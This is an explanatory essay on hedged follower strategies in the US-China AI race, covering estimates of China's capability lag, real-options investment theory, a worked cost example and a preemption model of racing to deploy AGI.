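# Hedged follower strategies that keep the option to sprint toward AGI

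## What a hedged follower strategy is

A hedged follower strategy is a way for a country to stay competitive in artificial intelligence without spending what it would take to lead. Its companies stay a short distance behind the leading developers and reproduce their results at lower cost. Its government keeps computing power, skilled people and administrative capacity ready for an all-out national effort that it may never order. The strategy suits a government that doubts AI will give the winner lasting dominance but isn't sure enough to rule it out. China is the main candidate, since its companies trail the American leaders by months and have less money and computing power, though analysts disagree about whether Beijing is hedging.

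### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at or above human level. Some definitions are stricter than others. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* applies the term to systems that match or exceed human performance on most cognitive tasks. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay on Chinese industrial policy in the journal American Affairs, requires them to outperform expert humans in virtually every domain. A government that waits for signs of AGI would raise the alarm earlier under the looser Brookings definition.

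The frontier is the most capable AI at a given time, including unreleased systems. There is always a frontier, however far off AGI may be. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, including the two models that lead Epoch's capability rankings. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. Unreleased systems matter because outsiders can measure a follower's distance only from models they can test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the independent analyst scaling01 (2026), points out that Anthropic's employees had access to a version of the company's Mythos Preview model about six weeks before its launch in April 2026.

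A fast follower lets others pioneer and reproduces their results soon afterwards at lower cost. Following is cheaper partly because the pioneer has already shown which direction works. Followers can also use distillation, training a model on a stronger one's outputs. Anthropic has reported large-scale distillation by three Chinese laboratories. Brookings treats this as only part of the explanation for their performance, since Chinese developers also publish real engineering advances. One is quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision and can halve the memory it needs.

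A sprint is a concentrated national effort to reach AGI within a few years, at many times normal spending. Latent sprint capacity is everything a government could use for a sprint that is now used for something else or held in reserve. Examples include a data center that runs a chatbot for shoppers and an engineer who tunes a recommendation system.

### Three postures that look similar

A country that races now spends the full amount up front because it believes arriving second would be ruinous or at least very damaging. A permanent follower copies the leaders, as a hedger does, and in a quiet year their laboratories may look exactly alike, but the permanent follower has made no preparations to do anything else. A country that ignores the frontier puts its effort into applications, using whatever models it can buy or download.

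*National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* traces a respectable argument for ignoring the frontier to the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who compared AI to electricity. He argued that after the basic breakthrough, the gains go to the many engineers who find uses for it. A government that fully believed this would have little reason to prepare for a sprint toward AGI.

Unlike a permanent follower, a hedged follower spends money in ways that only make sense if it might later sprint. For example, it might keep more chips than its current products need, or a team that continues to train very large models at a loss. Outsiders will find this spending hard to identify, because nearly everything a sprint requires also has an ordinary use.

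### What the hedger pays for, and what it puts off

Near-frontier laboratories are the most visible expense. They employ people who have trained large models, and a country without them would have to begin its sprint by learning how. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. The Chinese laboratories must duplicate much of one another's work, but the country can lose several of them and still keep up.

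China also supports access to chips and the power to run them. In 2022 its central planning agency launched a national computing network of eight hubs and ten data center clusters, which sends work from the coastal cities to western provinces with cheap energy. Cities give vouchers to companies that rent computing power to train models. These typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost, according to *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, and Hangzhou has offered single vouchers worth up to $1.1 million.

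The same essay describes much of what would count as trained people and state machinery. Joint institutes link universities with companies and local governments. A national AI fund, seeded with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), requires provinces to contribute their own money. Provincial officials win promotion by delivering visible results in the sectors Beijing has picked, so local governments quickly adopt Beijing's new priorities.

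Beijing's stated purpose is to spread AI through the economy, and most of these outlays serve that purpose well enough, so none of this proves that anyone is preparing a sprint. The holding cost, which is what the follower pays each year to keep the option to sprint usable, includes only the spending that ordinary uses would not justify.

The hedger puts off the full cost of a race, and American spending gives an idea of how large that cost is. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Total American spending on AI computing infrastructure is projected to exceed $2.8 trillion by 2029.

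### Why doubt makes the hedge attractive

A government may not know whether AGI would bring a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist or catch up. It could pay for a race and then find that AI spreads like earlier technologies, with latecomers doing nearly as well, or it could stay out and find that the winner does gain a decisive advantage. A hedged follower strategy limits the loss from the first mistake and leaves some chance of repairing the second. It works like what economists call a real option, which is the ability, without the obligation, to make a large investment later, once more is known.

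A hedged follower strategy suits governments that are unsure whether AGI would be decisive. A government certain that it would be should race at once if it can afford to, while one certain of the opposite should save the cost of preparing. The range of uncertainty over which hedging makes sense depends on how much the preparations cost and how likely a late sprint is to succeed.

### How far behind China is

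The best-documented public measure of capability is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale using a method from educational testing. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, the capability at which a model would score 50 percent, and a slope *a*, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. In the usual form of such a model, a system of capability *C* should score 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))). Epoch finds the values that best fit all the observed results together. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points can be roughly converted into time.

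Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026. The nearest Chinese comparison is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for it, with a 90 percent interval from about 154 to 158. The difference is 18.5 points, but the gap varies with release dates, and this comparison is between a July model and a November one. When Kimi K3 came out, the best American model on general release scored 160, less than five points ahead.

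Turning it into months also requires choosing a start date. The backward-looking gap is the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level. scaling01 put this at 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3 at its release, or about six months using fitted trend lines. The same model is eight to nine months behind if the count starts from the day Fable 5.2 appeared. Any newer Chinese model with a higher score would shorten that.

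The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier, and it is the more important number for a hedger. scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview about 11 months after its launch. If Chinese scores keep rising from Kimi K3's level at 13.8 points a year, the rate fitted to Moonshot's models, they would reach 174 around November 2027, a year after Fable 5.2.

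Other estimates in months fall in a similar range:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months on its index from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a low of four and a high of 14.
- CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind after evaluating it in April 2026 on its own set of benchmarks.
- The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in August that leading Chinese open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the figure had been six to ten, NDTV reported.

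The newest figure comes from Ahmed (2026), who warned on November 27 in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months and blamed export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. A warning about what may happen carries less weight than a measured score, but this one is consistent with the index arithmetic. Four to nine months is a fair summary of the lag for late 2026, and the upper half looks more likely since the American releases of the autumn.

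The press reports much smaller gaps, usually as percentages. Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7 percent gap, citing Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence found a 6 percent gap in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent. These figures are consistent with a lag of several months, since 3 percent of a score of 160 on Epoch's scale is about five points, or four months of progress at the recent pace.

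The answer also depends on the task. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 ranked first in front-end coding, based on human preferences, but solved about 39 percent of the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, where the best American models came close to 90 percent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks.

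Some observers think China has essentially caught up. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the belief that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. An index published by the firm Artificial Analysis supports this view, since scaling01 found a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on it. But agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of that index, so it mostly shows that China is very close in commercially useful work. The broader measure seems a better guide for a government wondering about AGI.

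### Two patterns of investment

US AI investment is concentrated on the frontier. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) estimates that US firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025, and describes the US as betting on raw capability and China as betting on adoption at scale. China spreads narrower investments across manufacturing, consumer products and open models, and its AI Plus plan aims for 70 percent "deep integration" of AI in six key areas by 2027. Both approaches carry risks. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* warns that US growth now depends heavily on one technological path, since the economy grew by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 if data centers are excluded. Chinese subsidies draw in so many competitors that profits collapse, as they did among electric car makers. It is also unclear whether China is ahead in adoption, because the surveys CSIS compares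 contradict one another.

### Chosen and accidental hedges

A country can become a hedged follower without deciding to. Brookings attributes China's approach partly to necessity, because American export controls and more limited funding make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match their rivals' computing power. According to Bogaart and colleagues, only about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, compared with 72 percent to the United States. A company that can't buy enough chips to race will economize and follow, whatever its founder believes about AGI.

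A would-be racer can be distinguished from a government that has chosen to hedge when the constraint loosens, because the racer buys everything it can get while the hedger mostly carries on as before. One partial test came after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, when Beijing limited imports to favor its own chip industry. That is odd behavior for a government that believes the next two years will settle everything. It fits a hedge, but it fits industrial protection just as well, and a single episode isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

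China could also appear to have a well-balanced hedge that nobody designed. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu say openly that they are trying to build AGI, while ministries push factory robots and provinces outbid one another for data centers. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes the central government as "not having yet decided on any single approach."

The distinction between deliberate and accidental hedging matters most when someone wants to sprint. A government that chose to hedge has presumably thought about what evidence would lead it to sprint and who would give the order. An accidental hedger may have the same resources but no such plan. If it hedged because of a chip shortage, that shortage will also limit its sprint.

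### Three questions

Whether or not a country chose the strategy, its success depends on early warning, the ability to sprint, and how rivals react. The follower needs convincing evidence that AGI is close and would be decisive, early enough to act on it, even though it may never have seen the strongest systems. To sprint, the country would have to make chips now scattered among many companies work together, and quickly redirect people and agencies that have other jobs. Rivals may treat its unused capacity to sprint as a reason for restraint, or they may conclude that a race is already under way and speed up, which would leave the follower less time than it had planned on.

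## The case for waiting with the option to sprint

The best argument for a hedged follower strategy comes from the economics of irreversible investment. Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), set out the standard theory for companies deciding when to build a plant or develop a product. These companies usually can't recover the money they spend, and they remain uncertain about the payoff. Under those conditions, a company should invest only when the project looks profitable by a wide margin, and the margin should grow with the uncertainty.

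The same reasoning applies to a government that is unsure about AGI, because most of the money spent on a sprint could not be recovered. If the government orders the sprint today when it could wait and learn more, it spends the budget and also gives up the chance to find out first that the sprint was unnecessary.

### What waiting is worth

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates the value of waiting with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building the factory now has an expected net value of $300, so the usual rule is to build it. But if the company waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected net value is $386. The company gives up the first year's sale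 but avoids paying $800 for a factory that would be worth $550 if the price fell.

The extra $86 is the value of being able to wait. If the factory costs less than $642, that value disappears because the lost year of sales outweighs the protection waiting gives. At $800, waiting beats building now unless the chance of a price rise is above 88 percent. A company can therefore be fairly confident that an investment will work out and still be right to wait.

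Real projects don't settle down after a year. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), McDonald and Siegel worked out the best time to invest when a project's value keeps changing at random. In the version that Pindyck presents, the investor should wait until the project's value, V, reaches a threshold, V*:

V* = I·b/(b − 1)

b = 1/2 − (r − d)/s² + √[((r − d)/s² − 1/2)² + 2r/s²]

The symbols have these meanings:

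- I is the cost of the investment, which the investor can't recover.
- r is the risk-free interest rate per year.
- s is the volatility of V, meaning the standard deviation of its percentage change over a year.
- d is the yearly cost of waiting, as a share of V. Formally, it is the return that investors would require for owning the project, minus the expected growth rate of V.
- b is the percentage by which the option to invest gains value when V rises by 1 percent. It is greater than 1 whenever waiting has a cost.

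If r and d are both 4 percent and s is 20 percent, b is 2 and V* is 2I, so the investor should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. If volatility is 40 percent, b falls to about 1.37 and V* rises to about 3.7I. These results don't depend on the investor disliking risk. Uncertainty makes waiting valuable because an investor who waits can invest after good news and decline after bad news, so a wider spread of outcomes raises the potential gains without increasing the losses.

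A higher cost of waiting, d, lowers the threshold for investing. If d doubles to 8 percent, the threshold at 20 percent volatility drops from 2I to about 1.4I. If d is very large, V* is barely above I and the investor should invest in anything that looks profitable. Pindyck notes that d can stand for competitors entering the market or expanding. For a government considering AGI, d would include the ground lost each year to the leaders. Much of the disagreement between hedgers and racers is about the size of that loss.

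A sprint is also only partly irreversible. Pindyck notes that any industry can use computers, but that they resell for well below their purchase price even when new. A government that raced and then found that AGI was not decisive would still own data centers that could serve ordinary customers. It would have lost the electricity, the engineers' time, and probably a good part of the hardware's value. This makes the case for waiting somewhat weaker than the formula implies.

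### Buying the right to invest later

The company with the widget factory has its option without doing anything to prepare, whereas a country has to prepare for a sprint in advance. *Capabilities as Real Options* (2001), by Kogut and Kulatilaka, makes the same point about companies, arguing that because organizations change slowly, only those that have already invested in the right capabilities can respond when an opportunity appears.

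Economists call this kind of investment a growth option. The company makes a small investment now so that it can make a much larger one later. In *Strategic Growth Options*, Kulatilaka and Perotti (1998) found that in markets with few competitors, greater uncertainty can be a reason to make the early investment when it brings a strong competitive advantage. Uncertainty about AGI can therefore support the hedger's position by discouraging a sprint while encouraging preparation for one.

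Research is a particularly good candidate for early spending. In *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, Crouzet and Eberly (2026) distinguish spending on equipment, which uncertainty tends to delay, from spending on research and development, which it can increase. Their example is a drug company, which has to run trials rather than wait to learn whether a drug works, and can abandon the project if the trials go badly. Crouzet and Eberly show that more uncertainty makes this option to abandon more valuable. A follower that trains its own large models is in the same situation to some extent. It can read about the leaders' results for free, but it can learn how well its engineers and chips would cope with larger models only from its own training runs.

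Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, compares a company's options of deploying AI fully now, running a small pilot, or waiting, which correspond quite closely to racing, hedging and staying out. The company's gross profit from using AI is A·k·m, where A is the importance of the task, k is the company's own capability and m is the quality of the best AI available. Waiting gives the company a better m at no cost but leaves k unchanged. A pilot raises k, so the company gets more out of the same technology if it later deploys.

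In this model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the added capability exceeds the pilot's cost. This test is useful for a hedger because uncertainty about the future doesn't justify a budget by itself. A ministry that pays for idle data centers, for example, should be able to say how much they would improve a sprint.

Tewari also finds that faster progress can be a reason to commit later. A company that deploys now gets only part of the benefit of future improvements, because its systems are built around today's technology. If that part is small, better prospects for AI make deployment more attractive in general but less attractive today. A country that bought all the chips for its sprint this year would have a similar problem. However, Tewari, a venture investor, is writing about companies that buy AI from others, and the model leaves out competition. A country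 that sprints late might lose the contest entirely, rather than just some profit as a company would.

A simpler case for preparation doesn't depend on option theory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that experts will probably disagree about AGI until it either arrives or clearly fails to. It recommends that the United States prioritize investments that are useful in every scenario, such as technical talent and systems for monitoring AI progress, over speculative bets. The same advice would suit a follower if its preparations are also useful in every scenario, which is more likely to be true of trained engineers than of a large reserve of chips.

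### When a rival can move first

Waiting can make sense even when a rival might take the prize first. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2002) modeled two companies that could both start research toward the same patent, whose value rises and falls at random. Each company can pay a fixed cost at any time to begin, and from then on has a constant chance per year of making the discovery. The first to succeed gets the patent's whole value.

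In one equilibrium, a company starts early to avoid being second. But Weeds found that for some parameter values there is another equilibrium, in which both companies wait even longer than a company with no competitor would. Each knows that if it starts, the other will soon follow, and neither wants to set off an expensive race before the patent is valuable enough. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners, who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until someone breaks away near the end.

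Mutual delay is more likely when the patent's value is volatile and when research is slow. With an interest rate of 4 percent and a patent value with 40 percent volatility and no trend, Weeds's equations barely allow mutual delay if each company working alone would need ten years on average to make the discovery. If each would need five years, they rule it out, because going first is too tempting. Even with the ten-year figure, the equilibrium with an early start remains possible.

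This is only moderately reassuring for a hedger, because a sprint is supposed to take a few years and the American companies have already started. For China, the more relevant part of the model is probably what the second company does after the first has started. With the ten-year figure, the second company waits until the patent is worth about 2.1 times the break-even value, compared with 3.7 times for a company that has no competitor. With the five-year figure, the multiple is about 1.8. Competition therefore greatly reduces the value of waiting but doesn't eliminate it.

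Two features of AI don't fit the model well, and they have opposite effects on the case for waiting. Weeds assumes that if the leader hasn't made the discovery by the time a follower starts, the two are equally likely to make it from then on. But AI companies learn from experience and keep what they have learned, which makes an early start more valuable than the model allows. Followers in AI also learn a great deal from the leaders, and Weeds notes that such spillovers give a company another reason to wait.

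Doubt about whether AGI will be decisive also strengthens the case for waiting. According to *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026), Hoppe (2000) showed that a race to adopt a new technology can turn into a waiting game as the technology becomes less likely to be profitable. A government that gives AGI a 10 percent chance of being decisive is closer to that situation than one that gives it 60 percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) assumes that the loser gets almost nothing and concludes that waiting is then pointless.

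### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for a real country. They are in arbitrary units, where racing now costs 100.

Suppose that keeping up with the leader is worth 1,000 if AGI is decisive and nothing if it isn't. A country that races now has a 50 percent chance of keeping up. A country that hedges pays 15 in total for preparations while it waits. If AGI is going to be decisive, the hedger has an 80 percent chance of catching the warning and ordering a sprint, which costs 130 and succeeds 35 percent of the time. A hedger that sprints pays more than the racer for worse odds, but it pays for the sprint only if there is a warning. A country can also do nothing, which costs and gains nothing.

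Let p be the probability that AGI is decisive. The expected values are:

- Racing now: 0.5 × 1,000 × p − 100 = 500p − 100
- Hedging: 0.8 × (0.35 × 1,000 − 130) × p − 15 = 176p − 15
- Doing nothing: 0

The hedge is the best choice when p is between about 8.5 percent and 26 percent. Below that range the preparations aren't worth their cost, and above it the country should race. When p is 20 percent, racing has an expected value of zero and the hedge is worth 20.2. The hedger expects to pay about 36, compared with the racer's certain 100, because it has only a 16 percent chance of ordering the sprint. However, if AGI is decisive, the hedger has a 28 percent chance of keeping up, compared with 50 percent for the racer.

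How well the hedge does depends heavily on the warning and the sprint:

| Change to the example | Hedge is best when p is | Value of the hedge at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5–26% | 20.2 |
| The hedger catches only 40% of warnings | 17–21% | 2.6 |
| The hedger also has a 10% chance of a false alarm if AGI isn't decisive | 15–23% | 9.8 |
| The sprint costs 200 | 12.5–22% | 9.0 |
| The sprint succeeds only 20% of the time | Never | −3.8 |

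A false alarm is expensive because the country pays for the whole sprint and gets nothing. If AGI has a 20 percent chance of being decisive, a 10 percent false-alarm rate means an 8 percent chance (80 percent times 10 percent) of wasting 130. The average loss is 10.4, or about half the value of the hedge.

Racing and doing nothing are both worth zero at a probability of 20 percent, so the hedge is the best choice over some range of probabilities only if it is worth more than zero at 20 percent. By this test, if everything else stays the same, the hedge is never the best choice at any probability if the hedger catches fewer than about 34 percent of warnings, the sprint's chance of success is below about 22 percent, the sprint costs more than about 256, or the preparations cost more than about 35. The hedge can therefore still be the best choice when the sprint costs nearly twice as much as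 planned, but not when the sprint's chance of success falls by much more than a third.

The example understates the case for racing because it assumes that a country can't change its mind once it starts. If the country could see halfway through that AGI wasn't going to be decisive, and stop in time to save half the money, racing would be worth 450p − 50, and the hedge would be best only when p is between about 8.5 and 13 percent. This seriously weakens the hedger's argument. The more easily a racer can stop and recover its costs, the less reason there is to wait, and some of the spending in a race on AGI is easy to stop. A government can cancel next year's chip orders, though it may find it harder to cancel a national mission that it has spent two years promoting.

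### Where the financial analogy strains

A financial option is a contract, enforceable in court, that sets what the holder can buy, at what price and until when. Weeds points out that few real options are backed by such a contract. Tewari cites an argument by Adner and Levinthal (2004) that an investment is a real option only if the holder has a credible right to go further, a limit on its losses, and a genuine decision to make later. A hedged follower can limit its losses, since it can stop paying for its preparations. Its right to go further is less secure, because a sprint may need chips that other countries could refuse to sell.

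The option to sprint would expire when someone else gained a decisive advantage, and nobody knows when that might happen. In Pindyck's formula the option never expires, but he notes that waiting loses its appeal when an option is about to run out, as with a mineral lease, or when a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one company. If the chance of losing the option is 10 percent a year, and r and d are both 4 percent, the investment threshold falls from 2I to about 1.5I at 20 percent volatility, and from 3.7I to about 2.1I at 40 percent. The hedger should still wait for some margin, but a much smaller one. If the yearly risk is much higher, the margin shrinks to almost nothing.

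The cost of exercising the option also rises. A stock option has a fixed exercise price, but the cost of catching the leaders depends on how far they have gone. Bogaart and colleagues reported in June 2026 that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, which is growth of roughly 55 percent a year. If the cost of a sprint grew at the same rate, it would rise from 130 to 256, the breaking point in the worked example, in about a year and a half. This is probably too pessimistic, since a country that raced from the beginning would also face rising costs. But a hedger's estimate of the cost of its sprint will be badly out of date within a couple of years unless the hedger updates it.

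A sprint may also become harder as it begins to succeed. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower advances through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the follower gets ahead, it has only its own research to rely on. A country that is very good at following has shown that it can use other people's discoveries, but that is only partial evidence that it could make the next ones.

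Other countries can see at least part of a sprint and may speed up in response, which makes success less likely. By contrast, someone who uses an option to buy a few shares doesn't change the company. The option to sprint is worth more if rivals are slow to notice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds the same effect among AI companies that have agreed to slow down. The longer the others take to respond, the bigger the lead a company can build by breaking away. But secrecy can also prolong a race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two rivals that would each prefer to stop a dangerous race if the other did. When each is slow to find out whether the other has stopped, they may both race forever. A hedger that hides its preparations well enough to surprise its rivals therefore can't also expect its restraint to make them slow down.

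A stock option earns nothing until the holder uses it, but near-frontier AI work earns ordinary returns, which helps the hedger. Laboratories sell access to their models, and data centers rent out capacity. Suppose that in the worked example ordinary income covered 10 of the 15 that the hedger spends. Hedging would then be better than doing nothing at any probability above about 3 percent. If the racer also recovered 25 of its 100, hedging would be the best choice between about 3 percent and 22 percent. Ordinary income therefore strengthens the case for hedging over doing nothing more than it strengthens the case for hedging over racing.

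Stańczak and Struski model a somewhat similar situation, in which two players earn money while they wait but whoever moves last pays a penalty. The money comes from a stock that runs down with use, such as inventory or the remaining life of a machine, so the players can't wait forever. Stańczak and Struski mention unused AI computing capacity as another possible case. A follower's chips fit this description reasonably well, since they earn income by serving customers and become less useful for a sprint every year. The comparison is limited because the players in the model commit to their dates in advance, while a hedger wants to be able to change its mind.

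### Can a follower keep up cheaply?

Critics could accept all of this theory and still reject the hedge as too expensive. To stay a few months behind an advancing frontier, a country has to buy new chips and train new models every year, and each generation costs more than the one before.

The best reply is that the cost of reproducing a given capability falls quickly. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), it cost $4.6 million to reach the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and only $450,000 two years later, a fall of about 70 percent a year. These figures are old and cover a single model, but they allow a rough estimate. If the cost of the frontier grows by 55 percent a year while the cost of matching any fixed capability falls by 70 percent a year, a follower six months behind would pay about 45 percent as much as the leader. A follower nine months behind would pay about 30 percent,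 and one a year behind about 20 percent.

Actual followers seem to have done better than this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports a similar ratio between the countries, with private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. It finds that the American advantage in money and computing infrastructure had not produced a durable lead in capability. The investment figures exaggerate the difference because they leave out Chinese government spending. Even so, a country probably doesn't have to spend nearly as much as the leader to stay within a year of it.

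There are some signs that following is getting harder. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models, which include many of the leading Chinese models, were an average of four months behind the best closed models in the first part of 2026. Bogaart and colleagues noted that this gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The change is small and covers a short period, so it is weak evidence.

The critics have a stronger argument about how costs grow. If the leader's spending rises by 55 percent a year, a follower that spends a constant 30 percent as much will see its own spending rise at the same rate. In the worked example, hedging is never the best choice if the preparations cost more than about 35 in total. Suppose they cost 5 in the first year, after subtracting what they earn, and this net cost then grows by 55 percent a year. A three-year wait would cost about 25 and a four-year wait about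 43, so the hedge would be worth starting only if the government expected to learn the answer within three years. To slow the growth of the net cost, the hedger would need its income from ordinary products to grow faster than its costs.

A follower can make the hedge last longer by falling further behind. On the rough estimate above, letting its lag grow from six months to a year would cut its spending by more than half. But it would also begin its sprint from further back, with engineers who had less experience of training the largest models, so its chance of success would be lower. In the worked example, that chance can fall only from 35 percent to about 22 percent before the hedge is no longer worth having.

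## The case that waiting forfeits the race

A government that hedges assumes it will still have something to win when it orders its sprint. Supporters of an immediate sprint disagree. They argue that the first country to build AGI would take nearly everything, so a hedger would learn only after losing that AGI was decisive. By contrast, Dixit and Pindyck's investor can wait because the factory will still be worth building next year. The worked example in the previous section gave a late sprint a 35 percent chance of success, but if supporters of an immediate sprint are right, the chance is close to zero.

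The argument that waiting forfeits the race depends on the claims that coming second is worth very little and that a follower that starts late can't catch up. Both have to be true for the hedge to fail. A country that can still catch up doesn't have to settle for second place, and if second place is worth nearly as much as first, the country loses little by staying there.

### What second place is worth

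Tan gives a precise form to the claim that second place is worth very little. In this model, two countries are each able to deploy AGI. Whichever deploys first becomes the leader, and the other becomes the follower. The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the economic value of AGI.
- S is the follower's share of that value.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe, meaning that it does what its developers intend.
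- D is the cost to each country of the global catastrophe that follows if the AGI isn't safe.
- I is the cost of the project, which only the leader pays.

The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A country prefers leading to following when the leader's payoff is higher. The two payoffs are equal when (1 − 2S)πV = I, so the country should try to go first once V exceeds a preemption threshold:

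Preemption threshold = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The catastrophe, D, drops out of the calculation because both countries suffer it if the AGI is unsafe, no matter who deployed it. A country therefore can't protect itself by holding back. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect the peace to continue. A more destructive war makes a nuclear first strike less attractive, but a worse catastrophe doesn't change either country's incentive to go first in the AGI race.

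D does matter when a country compares deploying AGI with a world in which nobody deploys it. The leader's payoff is above zero only if V exceeds a break-even threshold:

Break-even threshold = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

If I = 1, π = 0.5, D = 10 and the follower gets nothing, the preemption threshold is 2 and the break-even threshold is 12. If AGI is worth 6, the leader expects to lose 3 and the follower expects to lose 5. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow, so they race. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region."

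Subtracting one threshold from the other gives the width of this region:

Break-even − preemption = ((1 − π)(1 − 2S)D − S·I) / ((1 − S)(1 − 2S)π)

The width grows with D at a rate of (1 − π)/((1 − S)π). In the example, each extra unit of D widens the region by 1 if S is zero, and by about 1.4 if S is 0.3. (Tan's Proposition 3 has the subtraction the wrong way round, so the sign it prints is wrong, but the conclusion that a worse catastrophe widens the region is correct.)

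This is bad news for a hedger that expects the leaders to slow down as the dangers become clearer. Tan argues that even a serious accident wouldn't slow the race unless it also changed the payoffs, for instance by prompting governments to require a large deposit that developers would forfeit if they deployed without a safety certificate. A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an even stronger reason to go first. If it thinks its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 45 percent, the preemption threshold in the example falls from 2 to 1. If it instead thinks its rival's AGI has a 60 percent chance of being safe, the threshold rises to 4.

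### How much depends on the follower's share

The thresholds change a great deal if the follower gets a reasonable share of the value. With the same values of I, π and D:

| Follower's share (S) | Preemption threshold | Break-even threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 17.1 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 21.8 |
| 0.5 | None | 24 |

The thresholds meet when S is about 0.45, and above that point countries no longer deploy AGI at an expected loss just to be first. When S is 0.5, the follower gets as much as the leader without paying for the project, so no country has a reason to preempt.

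Tan assumes that S is close to zero, reasoning that AGI would give the first country superhuman capabilities in every field, including military ones. That may be right, but it's an assumption about the technology, and it's the one a hedger doubts. Someone who expects AI to spread as electricity did would set S much higher.

S presumably also depends on how far behind the follower is. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, two rivals divide a prize according to their technology levels, x₁ and x₂. Rival 1's share is e^(γx₁) / (e^(γx₁) + e^(γx₂)), where γ measures how steeply the contest rewards being ahead. A follower that is one unit behind gets 27 percent when γ is 1, about 5 percent when γ is 3, and less than 1 percent when γ is 5. In a steep contest, closing part of the gap gains the follower almost nothing, so a sprint that halved China's lag would be worth little more than no sprint.

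In the same example, a country that follows closely gives the leader more reason to press on than one that follows at a distance, so the hedger's option expires sooner. The leader's proportional gain from advancing a little further is β + γ/(1 + e^(γg)), where g is its lead and β is what it would gain without any competition. If β is 0.3 and γ is 1, the gain is 0.8 when the rivals are level, 0.57 when the leader is one unit ahead and 0.35 when it is three units ahead.

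Fudenberg and Koh are less pessimistic than Tan about what a laggard gets. In their model, a laggard that stops advancing keeps earning from the technology it has already built, although it earns less as the leader pulls further ahead. But stopping is permanent, so the laggard isn't a hedger that can sprint later, and the model can't be used to estimate what the option to sprint is worth.

### What the preemption model leaves out

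Tan's model has a similar limitation. AGI's value rises and falls at random, as in the standard theory of investment, but the two thresholds don't depend on this because they come from comparing payoffs at the moment someone deploys. Tan leaves valuing the option to wait to future research. The model therefore shows only that a country would rather be the leader than the follower if one country is about to deploy, not that waiting is worthless.

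If nobody is about to deploy, a country that waits doesn't immediately become the follower. Tan accepts this, noting that a leader with reliable evidence that its rival is far from AGI could ignore the pressure to preempt and take the time to make its system safe. The pressure would return as the rival got close.

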